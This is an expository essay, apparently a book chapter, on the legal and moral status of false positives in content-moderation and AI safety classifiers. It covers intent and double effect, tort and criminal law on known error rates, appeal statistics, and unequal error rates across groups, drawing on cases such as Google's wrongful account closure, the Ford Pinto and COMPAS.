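Suppose leaving up an illegal post costs a platform an average of $1,000 in legal risk, while removing a lawful one costs it $10 in lost goodwill. By the cost rule, the platform saves money by removing anything with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal. That threshold reflects only the platform's own costs. Counting a $240 loss to each user whose lawful post is removed would raise it to 20%, and counting the harm that illegal posts do to their victims would lower it again.

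A platform can ignore users' losses without intending them. The platform wants to avoid liability, and it would do so just as well if every lawful post stayed up. Similarly, a platform that saves money by employing fewer reviewers would be glad if the decisions nobody checked were all correct.

The platform's intention is different when it doesn't want to find out whether a post is lawful. For example, a customer writes that a restaurant has rats, and the owner threatens to sue. The platform deletes the review rather than pay a lawyer to investigate. Like the police with the abandoned suitcase, it intends to remove this review but does not intend to remove a lawful one.

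Now suppose a government minister, angry about an accurate article, threatens the platform with a new tax. The platform knows the article is lawful and removes it anyway. It still wants only to stay out of trouble, but this time removing lawful speech is its means of doing so, and the plan would fail if the article stayed up. So a company can't show that it didn't intend to remove lawful speech just by pointing out that its aim was to protect itself.

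### A father's medical photographs

In 2022, The New York Times wrote about a San Francisco father it called Mark. His toddler had a painful genital swelling, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection. But Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Google closed the account and reported him, and he lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of family photographs.

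A police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had been unable to reach Mark because Mark's phone number and email no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, but Google refused to restore the account.

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and penalises those that knowingly fail to, but it doesn't require them to search for it. Reporting doubtful images therefore protects a company that does search, while much of the burden of checking them falls on the police and on people like Mark. But Google had no use for the error, because its scanning would still have found abuse and protected the company if it had never flagged an innocent parent.

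Google's later refusal to reopen Mark's account needs a different justification, because by then the company knew whom it was shutting out and why the police had cleared him. If its staff honestly disagreed with the police, Mark was still a mistaken target. But if they kept the account closed because reopening it might expose the company to criticism, they were using his exclusion as a means of avoiding that criticism.

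In mid-2025, many Instagram users made similar complaints. The BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and that Meta restored several accounts after journalists contacted its press office. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook groups but denied a wider one. Its precision figures cover removed content rather than closed accounts, so they don't show whether the problem was wider. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has since agreed to examine how the company disables accounts.

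A platform could also profit directly from wrongful bans by selling faster access to human support. The bans remain a side effect as long as the platform would be willing to fix the errors and lose those sales. If it left a known fault in place because frightened users were buying subscriptions, it would intend at least the bans.

### What can successful appeals show about errors?

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to affected users, and requires all but the smallest to offer free appeals. Their public reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed roughly 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. In the first half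 of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

People who appeal are not a random sample, so these figures don't mean that 30% or 52% of all moderation decisions are wrong. Someone who knows that their post broke the rules may not appeal, and those who go on to an outside body probably have unusually strong cases or are unusually persistent. We also can't count every unchallenged decision as correct, since many people give up.

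The next table shows how misleading reversal rates can be. A hypothetical platform makes a million removals, 100,000 of them wrong. Its reviewers grant 80% of the appeals that deserve to succeed and 5% of those that don't. In the second column, the platform has made appeals more tedious, so fewer wrongly treated users complete one, while spammers, who automate their appeals, file as many as before.

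| | Simple appeals | Tedious appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Successful appeals | 4,450 | 1,250 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 32% | 12.5% |
| Share of all removals reversed | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of all removals that are wrong | 10% | 10% |

With simple appeals, the platform could accurately advertise that it reverses only 0.4% of its removals, while a critic could accurately complain that nearly a third of appeals succeed. Neither figure is close to the true share of removals that are mistaken, which is 10%. Making appeals tedious lowers both figures without preventing any mistakes.

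Reviewers also make mistakes. Mark's appeals failed, so a count of reversals would treat the closure of his account as correct. A platform can get a better estimate by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of removals, including those that nobody challenged. Even that estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement and the rules they apply. When Meta changed its reviewers' training in 2025, its estimates of how much nudity and violence people saw rose, which the company attributed largely to the new labelling.

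Removals also give us no information about harmful material that stays up, so we need to know what happens when users report it. In 2023, according to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%.

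A platform can learn where some of its mistakes are from successful appeals and valid reports. If it foresees its errors but doesn't intend them, it has a reason to use this information to find similar cases and correct the classifier. A platform that restores only the posts of people who complain keeps whatever it gains from the remaining errors. It may just be saving money, but the longer it leaves a profitable fault in place after learning how to fix it, the harder it is to believe that the profit isn't part of the reason.

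## Does tort or criminal law treat a known error rate as intent?

Under the failure test, the designer of the chemical weapons filter foresees her false positives but doesn't intend them, because her plan would work as well without them. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, defines intent more broadly. In the United States, a person who acts while substantially certain that a harm will result can count as intending it, and anyone who runs a large classifier is certain that it will flag harmless cases. Most legal writers still don't treat a known error rate as intent, but they disagree about where to draw the line.

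### Why the label matters

*What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a driver who can save her own life only by turning her car towards a pedestrian. She doesn't want to hit him but knows that she almost certainly will. If she injures him, she is liable for battery, the tort of harmful or offensive contact, even if turning was permissible. If the turn had only a 5% chance of injuring him, courts would treat the case as negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and she would owe him nothing as long as the risk was reasonable. Ramakrishnan doubts that any consistent set of moral principles explains the difference.

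A designer sued for negligence can argue that 20 more catches were worth 9,000 more wrongful blocks. That argument is a much weaker defence if the blocks are an intentional tort, although the law excuses some intentional harm, such as harm done in self-defence.

*Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore, 2002) explains that both tort and criminal law treat intentional wrongs as worse than reckless ones, and reckless wrongs as worse than negligent ones. The more serious categories carry longer sentences in criminal law and, in tort, punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?* (Simons, 2006) adds that an intentional wrongdoer is liable for a broader range of consequences than a careless one. But proving intent can leave a victim uncompensated, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured intended,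 and a small company may be unable to pay the damages itself.

### Substantial certainty and its limits

Under section 1 of the Third Restatement, a person intends a consequence if she acts either with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result. CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an online casebook, reproduces the section.

The certainty part of the definition deliberately includes people who regret the harm they do. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, defend it with the case of someone who acts to get one result, knowing that the act will also cause a second, unwelcome one. They point out that such a person prefers causing the unwelcome result to not acting at all, which is close to Peet's idea that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping. On this definition, even the tactical bomber intends the deaths of the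 children beside the factory.

If this rule had no limit, every large business would be an intentional wrongdoer. Comment e of the Restatement therefore counts substantial certainty as intent only if the defendant knows that the harm will fall on one particular person, or on a member of a small group in a localized area. It gives three examples of people and companies that foresee injuries but don't intend them. A landowner who commissions a high-rise can confidently predict that some workers will be seriously injured, a railway company knows that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife manufacturer knows that some customers will cut themselves. Simons calls this limit an imperfect solution but a good start, and agrees that a manufacturer shouldn't be liable merely for knowing that its product will hurt some users.

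A chatbot company with ten million users is like the knife manufacturer. It knows that its filter will block some harmless requests, but its users are neither a small class nor concentrated in one place.

A classifier that serves a single school is a harder case. Suppose a school with 600 pupils installs a weapon detector, and the supplier knows from trials there that false alarms will lead police to handcuff about five innocent pupils a year. Everyone at risk is in the same building, so the area is localized. The comment gives no number for a small class, so it is unclear whether 600 people qualify, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

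Henderson and Twerski would probably say that the supplier doesn't intend the handcuffing. In their view, intent requires a single act that leads directly to the harm and is close to it in time and place. A baseball player who bats all season will almost certainly hit a spectator with a foul ball, but he doesn't believe that any particular swing will. They also conclude that an employer who permanently removes a machine's safety guard to speed up production doesn't intend the resulting injury. Removing the guard is a single act, and the machine will injure a worker sooner or later, but no particular use of it is likely to. Setting a threshold resembles removing the guard, since the designer acts once and the harm comes later, as other people use the system. However, they acknowledge that in 1993 an Ohio court left it to a jury to decide whether an employer who had removed a guard intended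 the injury.

Comment e also fits software poorly. The 25 beekeepers whose questions about acid vapour a filter always refuses are a small class, and the company may know that each of them will be refused, but they live all over the country. The limit to a localized area makes sense for dynamite, which hurts whoever is nearby, but much less for a classifier, which can affect the same few people wherever they are. A court that followed the wording strictly would treat the beekeepers like the knife company's customers, even though the AI company knows far more than the knife company about who will be harmed.

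If the beekeeper complains and the company confirms its mistake but keeps refusing her, there is a particular victim, so the limit no longer helps the company. She would still struggle to sue, because the Restatement's general rule about intentional harm covers physical harm, and a refused answer is not physical harm. Even if her bees died because treatment came late, she would have to show that the company, which never touched the hive, was legally responsible for their deaths.

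### Can a mistaken detention be an intentional tort?

Some intentional torts don't require the defendant to intend any harm. In *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana case (reprinted by CALI), a welder sprayed gas from his torch between a colleague's legs as a joke and gave him second-degree burns. The jury found no intentional tort. The appeal court reversed the verdict because the welder had intended the gas to touch his colleague or known that it would, which was enough for battery. Courts disagree about whether a person must also intend the contact to be harmful or offensive. Simons thinks this further intent is unnecessary, because requiring it would let practical jokers escape liability.

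Suppose a classifier running on a shop's cameras wrongly flags a customer as a thief, and a guard locks her in an office. Morally, she is a mistaken target, because the guard meant to detain her but didn't mean to detain an innocent person. He still meets the intent requirement for the tort of false imprisonment, because he meant to confine her. His mistake matters only to his defence, since many American states let shops briefly detain people whom they reasonably suspect of theft.

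The guard's defence may then depend on the system's precision. An alert may give him reasonable grounds if nine in ten alerts are correct, but an alert alone can't if fewer than one in a hundred is correct, as at threshold A. A shop that knows this figure would find it hard to argue otherwise. A known error rate can therefore defeat a defence to an intentional act, even if it doesn't show intent.

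The company that built the cameras, by contrast, never meant to confine this customer. False imprisonment requires an intention to confine, so it doesn't currently cover companies whose carelessly designed or deployed AI surveillance foreseeably gets innocent customers detained. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could reasonably extend negligence law to these cases, or create a new tort of recklessly causing false imprisonment.

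### Does negligence law already use double effect?

Many lawyers have denied that double effect has any place in law. Glanville Williams, a leading scholar of English criminal law, wrote in 1958 that a result foreseen as certain is "the same as if it were desired or intended". But Lyons (2006), in *Balancing Acts*, argues that the doctrine is central to negligence law. If foreseeing a harm were the same as intending it, courts could not distinguish negligent wrongs from intentional ones.

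Lyons matches the conditions for negligence to those for double effect. A negligent driver intends to drive fast, not to hit a pedestrian, and hitting one doesn't help him arrive sooner, so the harm is neither his end nor his means. As in double effect, he is at fault only if his purpose doesn't justify the danger.

One of Lyons's cases concerns a four-year-old who lost a foot while playing on a railway turntable in Nebraska. In 1902, the state's supreme court accepted that useful machinery will occasionally kill or maim someone. It still held the railway liable, because a lock would have interfered very little with the turntable's use. In a New York case from 1941, a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab to escape an armed robber, and the cab injured a mother and her child. The court found him not liable because he had created the danger to save his own life.

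These cases show a resemblance, but they don't refute Williams. He was writing about results a person foresees as certain, while most negligence cases concern risks. A court can treat foreseen certainty as intent and still treat lesser risks as negligence, as the Restatement does.

Lyons has a better argument about the boundary between the two categories. He asks why courts should weigh a harm against the good it accompanies when the harm is merely likely, but not when it is almost certain. The question is more pressing for classifiers because harm may be almost certain only because there are many users, as with the 100 small companies that merged. If certainty alone turned a reasonable risk into an intentional wrong, a large company would lose its defence because of its number of users.

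Treating the choice as negligence wouldn't excuse every threshold that passes a cost-benefit test. Lyons rejects the view that reasonable care means maximising total benefit. He argues people pursuing ordinary goods, such as transport or profit, should not expose others to a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious injury, but may do so when they are trying to save a life. On his account, a company could more easily defend dangerous false alarms from a system that detects guns than from one that detects stolen sandwiches, even if the total value of the sandwiches exceeded the harm from the injuries.

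### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness in criminal law

Criminal codes divide up mental states more finely than tort law does, and different countries draw the lines in different places.

| Law | Mental state | When it applies to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code (US) | Purpose | The person consciously aims at the result |
| Model Penal Code (US) | Knowledge | The person is practically certain of causing it |
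| Model Penal Code (US) | Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it |
| English law | Intention | The person aims at it, or realises that it is virtually certain |
| German law | Dolus eventualis | The person sees that it may happen and accepts it |

The English rule comes from *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a man lost his temper and killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that when a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, a jury could find the intention for murder only if such harm was virtually certain and he knew it. The trial judge had told the jury that a substantial risk was enough, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Lawyers still debate whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is itself intention or only strong evidence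 of it.

German courts can find intention at much lower probabilities. In a 1955 case, two men planned to strangle a man unconscious with a leather strap and rob him. They feared this might kill him, so they tried a sandbag instead. When the bag burst, they used the strap, and he died. They had hoped he would live, but the Federal Court of Justice upheld their convictions for intentional killing because they had gone ahead while accepting that he might die. They would have been negligent if they had seriously trusted that he would survive.

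Most false positives would not be crimes under any of these rules, however certain the designer was that they would occur, because a mental state makes someone a criminal only when it accompanies something the law forbids. Refusing to answer a beekeeper's question isn't an offence, and closing a customer's account by mistake generally isn't either.

Legal systems diverge when an error could kill. Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot to one hospital, and its misuse filter sometimes blocks urgent questions about poisons. The company estimates a 30% chance that, over the filter's lifetime, a patient will die because a nurse didn't get an answer. The company doesn't aim at a death and isn't practically certain of one, so under the Model Penal Code it could be at most reckless. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk and a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, so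 the company could argue that the filter prevents more deaths than it causes. An English court would not find intention either. A German court would ask whether the people responsible accepted that a patient might die or seriously trusted that nurses would look elsewhere. It would be hard for them to claim such trust if they had put the 30% estimate in a report and done nothing about it. But German lawyers also recognise permitted risks, such as those of selling cars, for which careful people are not criminally responsible.

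If the company sells the chatbot to 20 similar hospitals and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death rises to about 99.9%. Read literally, the Code would then treat the company as knowing that it will cause a death, although no patient is in greater danger than before. Simons's principles of invariant culpability rule out this result, and in practice prosecutors don't charge tunnel builders with murder. The Code also has a general defence for people who cause harm to avoid a greater one.

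A designer's knowledge must also match the harm that occurs. Hurd and Moore explain that someone is a knowing wrongdoer only if the harm she caused is of the kind she foresaw. A designer who expects 10,000 refusals knows that people will go without answers, but she doesn't necessarily know that somebody will die. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence about the consequences of refusals as well as their number.

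Many legal systems punish people who knowingly make false reports to the police, which is an exception to the general rule that false positives aren't crimes. Under the Model Penal Code, being aware of a high probability that a fact exists usually counts as knowing it. A company that told the police that every user flagged at threshold A was planning an attack would be aware that each statement was about 99% likely to be false. It could avoid knowingly making false reports by saying only that an automated system had flagged the user and that the system's alerts are usually wrong.

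### Does measuring the error rate make a designer more liable?

A company that measures its false positives creates evidence that it knew about them, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody measure them.

The usual warning is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when hit from behind. In a 1973 memo, Ford estimated that changes to prevent fuel leaks would prevent 180 burn deaths and 180 serious burn injuries. It valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each of 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, for a total benefit of about $49.5 million. Fitting the changes to 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million. When the magazine Mother Jones publicised the memo in 1977, many readers concluded that Ford had decided to let its customers burn because it was cheaper.

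The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for federal regulators who were considering a new safety rule. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered all American cars and light trucks. The value of $200,000 per life came from the regulators. In the best-known Pinto lawsuit, a California jury never saw the memo but did hear other evidence that Ford had known about the danger and could have reduced it cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

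The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to such calculations in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a car company whose faulty wiring caused fires that killed four people a year. Correcting the fault in 40,000 cars would have cost $16 million, or $400 per car. Some participants read that the company had not analysed the risk in detail, and others that it had compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives it would save. Those who read about the comparison tended to favour larger punitive damages. Awards tended to be larger still when the company had placed a higher value on each life, and so had taken safety more seriously. Viscusi suggested that the larger figure gave jurors a higher starting point for their awards.

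Participants who read a page by themselves may not decide as a real jury would after weeks of evidence. But the results suggest that companies have reason to fear writing down the comparison that negligence law expects them to make.

The McDonald's coffee case of 1994 is often seen as another example. Stella Liebeck suffered third-degree burns when she spilled coffee that McDonald's served at least 20 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than comparable restaurants did. As Lyons recounts, the company had received about 700 burn complaints in ten years, and its expert called the number of burns "basically trivially different from zero". A juror later objected that "there was a person behind every number". The jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages, and Lyons thinks the company's statistical argument helped provoke the award. That is plausible, but the jurors may also have thought that selling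 slightly cooler coffee was an easy way to prevent terrible injuries. A designer who defends a filter by citing its 1% error rate should likewise expect to be asked about the people in that 1% and how easily she could have spared them.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*, Simons argues that a cost-benefit analysis is not in itself evidence of culpability. A company that counts the people it may hurt has at least considered them, while one that never thinks about them may care less. Culpability depends on what the analysis includes and what the company does with the result. If a platform counts only its own legal costs and not its users' losses, the analysis is evidence of indifference. An analysis that gives those losses fair weight is a good defence, provided the platform also corrects the errors that are cheap to correct.

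Refusing to measure a filter's error rate is also a poor way to avoid liability. In negligence, courts ask what a reasonable person would have known, so a company that should have tested its filter gains nothing by failing to. Recklessness and knowledge depend on what the defendant was actually aware of, so ignorance can help. The main limit on this is the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts treat people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out.

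In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company had copied a French manufacturer's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design.

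An engineer who receives 40 credible complaints from beekeepers and switches off the error reports probably meets both requirements for wilful blindness. A start-up that never suspected a problem does not, even if it was careless. The law treats the wilfully blind engineer as knowing only what she would have learned by measuring honestly. If that is just a 1% error rate, she has the same statistical knowledge as a designer who measured it, and the limit in comment e still applies. Unlike that designer, she can no longer show that she used the information well.

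### Who intends what an AI system does?

AI cases are harder because a program may cause harm in a way nobody chose. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that this unpredictability doesn't relieve developers of responsibility, because people choose an AI system's objective, its training data, how to deploy it and whether to correct it afterwards. He compares a developer to a dice maker. Someone who makes a die with a six on every side intends each six, while the maker of a fair die intends the odds but not any particular roll. If some rolls of the fair die cause harm, its maker is at most reckless or negligent, depending on what was foreseeable.

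The comparison with a die roll fits a threshold unusually well, because the designer chooses the error rate more directly than most developers choose anything about a model's behaviour. Hilbert's account would therefore make the designer answerable for the rate without treating each wrongful block as intended. But the comparison fails for the beekeepers whom a filter refuses every time. Once the company has learned of this pattern, it can't attribute the next refusal to chance.

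Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by replacing employees, who have intentions, with programs that don't. They propose a legal presumption that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and a standard of reasonable care for the people who design and use them. This would apply even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. They argue that liability sometimes depends on a person's actual intent in order to protect human freedom, for example so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence speakers, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

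On its own, their presumption would make nearly every false positive intentional, since any filter foreseeably produces them. Under the second half of the proposal, however, a designer is not liable if she can show that the threshold was reasonable. In the shop example, a company that replaced its guard with automatically locking doors could not avoid liability by saying that nobody meant to confine the customer. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective approach, in which courts would use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without granting the system legal personhood.

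Recent court decisions have dealt more with knowledge and design than with intent. In 2025, in a case about a 14-year-old boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was protected speech. According to Hilbert, Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. In 2026, a California jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" in designing Instagram and YouTube, and awarded punitive damages. The jury could make that finding without concluding that the companies wanted to hurt anyone, because California's definition of malice also covers despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Neither case was decided on a classifier's error rate, but a plaintiff could use the same definition against a company that knew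 its false alarms were injuring people and did nothing.

Strict liability, which requires neither intent nor carelessness, would make many of these distinctions unnecessary. The Restatement on products liability justifies it for manufacturing defects partly on the ground that, as Simons notes, manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control and so have in a sense deliberated about how many people their faulty products will injure. Designers who set a threshold seem to make a similar choice. But a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, as when one bottle in a million has a cracked neck. A filter that blocks the beekeeper is usually working as designed, so her complaint is about the design. Henderson and Twerski warn against treating injuries from a design as intended merely because the manufacturer expected them, since even well-designed products hurt people.

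The American Law Institute is preparing principles on civil liability for AI. Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the project, wrote in June 2026 that many scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI because its decisions are too opaque for victims to prove negligence. He objects that they overlook how much strict liability would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. The argument from opacity is also weaker for thresholds than for most of what an AI system does. A victim may never learn why a classifier gave her a high score, but a court can ask the company where it set the threshold, how many harmless cases it expected to catch and what it would have had to give up to catch fewer. Hilbert suggests that courts should presume an AI system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. That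 would be very difficult for a company that had never measured its errors.

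## What if the errors fall mainly on one group?

A filter that refuses every question about acid vapour mostly burdens beekeepers. When a filter's mistakes fall mainly on people of one race, religion or language, they may add to a history of unequal treatment, and a court may find them discriminatory. This can happen even if the classifier receives no data on anyone's race or religion and its scores are equally reliable for everyone.

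### One threshold, two false-positive rates

Suppose a jobs website scores adverts for fraud and removes any that score at least 0.5. It receives 1,000 adverts from the hills and 1,000 from the coast, where a gang of swindlers operates. The classifier gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. Both scores are calibrated, so in each region 60% of the adverts that score 0.6 are fraudulent, as are 10% of those that score 0.1.

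| | Hills | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts scoring 0.6 (removed) | 200 | 600 |
| Adverts scoring 0.1 (published) | 800 | 400 |
| Base rate of fraud | 20% | 40% |
| Honest adverts removed | 80 of 800 | 240 of 600 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Fraudulent adverts missed | 80 of 200 | 40 of 400 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

An honest advertiser on the coast is four times as likely to have an advert removed as an honest advertiser in the hills. But the website applies the same threshold to everyone, and a removed advert is equally likely to be fraudulent in both regions.

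Better calibration can't close this gap, because the scores are already calibrated. If b is a group's base rate, v the precision and c the share of harmful cases that the system catches, then:

**false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × c**

For the coast, this gives a false-positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 40%. If the system has the same precision in two groups and catches the same share of harmful cases in each, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate, unless the system produces no false positives.

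This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again. Long (2020) recounts the dispute in *Fairness in machine learning*. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so one would expect calibrated scores to produce unequal false-positive rates.

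### Does fairness require equal false-positive rates?

Long argues that a difference in error rates between groups is not in itself unfair. He imagines a teacher who marks two classes in the same way, and in each class 20% of the Bs should have been As. In the first class, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, two of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in the first class get a B, compared with 40% in the second. Filbert, one of the four, complains that his class was treated unfairly. Long replies that Filbert can complain about his wrong grade but not about the difference in error rates. He has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, since the teacher would have given his paper the same grade there.

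Whether the coastal advertiser is like Filbert depends on what produced her score. If the classifier uses only the text of her advert, it would have removed the same advert if she had posted it from the hills. If it also uses her telephone area code, which she shares with the gang, she would have done better living elsewhere. She then has a reason to wish she belonged to the other group, and Long's argument no longer applies to her. The website's operators can still reply that the area code is real evidence of fraud, but she may fairly object to being judged by her neighbours' crimes.

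Long also points out that equalising the rates can hurt the group it is meant to help. To bring the coastal rate down to 10%, the website could publish three-quarters of the coastal adverts that score 0.6. It would then remove 60 honest adverts instead of 240, but catch only 90 frauds instead of 360. If most people who answer coastal adverts live on the coast, coastal residents would suffer most of the harm from the additional fraud.

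The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman took a different view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we treat them. She therefore compared the ratio of false positives to misses in each group. In the hills, the website wrongly removes 80 adverts and misses 80 frauds, a ratio of one to one. On the coast, the ratio is six to one. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof.

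Long disagrees only with the idea that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. He accepts separate thresholds if the errors are worse for one group, as they would be if coastal employers had nowhere else to advertise. On either view, a team that finds a gap of 10% to 40% should investigate the cause, which determines what it should do next.

### Unequal errors in moderation and safety filters

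Different base rates explain the gap on the jobs website, but many gaps in moderation arise because the classifier misreads how some people write.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems on statements in eleven languages. Two of the three work for a company in the safety business, though they did not test its products. They chose harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it, so the false-positive rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary posts. They also included hateful statements without slurs or swearing.

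| System and language | Harmless statements flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Small Qwen3Guard model, English | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Small Qwen3Guard model, Hindi in Latin letters | 22.7% | 72.1% |

PolyGuard wrongly flagged more harmless posts and missed more hateful ones in Arabic than in English. A higher threshold for Arabic would spare some harmless posts but let through more hate. Qwen3Guard can seem lenient toward Hindi speakers because it wrongly flags few Hindi posts, but it also misses most of the implicit hate and leaves them exposed to it. Developers built both models to check requests to chatbots, so the models might do better at that task.

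In another of the five systems, a toxicity classifier, the typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A single threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the typical harmless statement in Portuguese but not in French. A difference in base rates of hate speech can't justify this gap, because the native speakers who built the test wrote or checked similar cases in each language.

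Dialects of one language can produce similar gaps. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for African American English and standard American English, and found a higher false-positive rate for African American English whatever threshold the operator chose. Calibration may not reveal such a fault if the people who labelled the examples made the same mistake. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its author's probable dialect. COMPAS has a similar weakness, because it predicts arrests, which may be a biased measure of crime.

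Words that name a group can also mislead a classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and missed hate expressed indirectly.

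Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show why the cause of a gap in error rates matters. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only statements with identical wording, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The model's main fault was therefore mishandling reclaimed slurs, not flagging every mention of Black people. Wang and Song also found that two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, often because the models treated the hostility as a personal quarrel.

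Which type of error is more common can vary by product as well as by group. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters in ten African languages and found that some, including Llama Guard, tended to miss harmful requests, while most of the others tended to flag safe ones.

Before acting on a gap in error rates between groups, a team should check that it isn't due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the team tests 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average. With 800 cases per language, the average difference falls to about three points.

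### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Suppose a state employment agency runs the jobs website, and most people on the coast belong to one ethnic minority. The agency's team measures the gap, discusses it and keeps the threshold at 0.5. Has the state discriminated on purpose?

The leading American case concerns jobs for veterans. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above all other applicants, and fewer than 2% of the state's women were veterans. Helen Feeney, a state employee, got the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. A lower court held that the harm to women was too inevitable to be unintended, and one judge compared it to a coin, which can't land tails up without having heads down.

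In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It accepted that the legislature must have known that most veterans were men, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness. The legislature must have "selected or reaffirmed" its policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effects on a group. Massachusetts wanted to help veterans, male or female, and would have achieved this just as well if half of them had been women.

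This standard is close to the failure test, and much narrower than the tort rule that substantial certainty can amount to intent. Under it, the agency's team has no discriminatory purpose if it keeps the threshold to catch fraud. But because the standard includes the word "reaffirmed", the team can't rely on the threshold's innocent origins if its reasons for keeping it have changed. If an official kept the threshold because hill employers wanted fewer competitors from the coast, the state would be acting because of the gap.

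Knowledge of an effect can still be evidence that it was intended. The Court said that when a policy's effect on a group is this inevitable, a strong inference that the legislature wanted it is reasonable, but called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The history of the veterans' law outweighed the inference. The inference would be harder to rebut if the agency's team had rejected a correction that caught just as much fraud and had no other drawback, and could give no reason for rejecting it.

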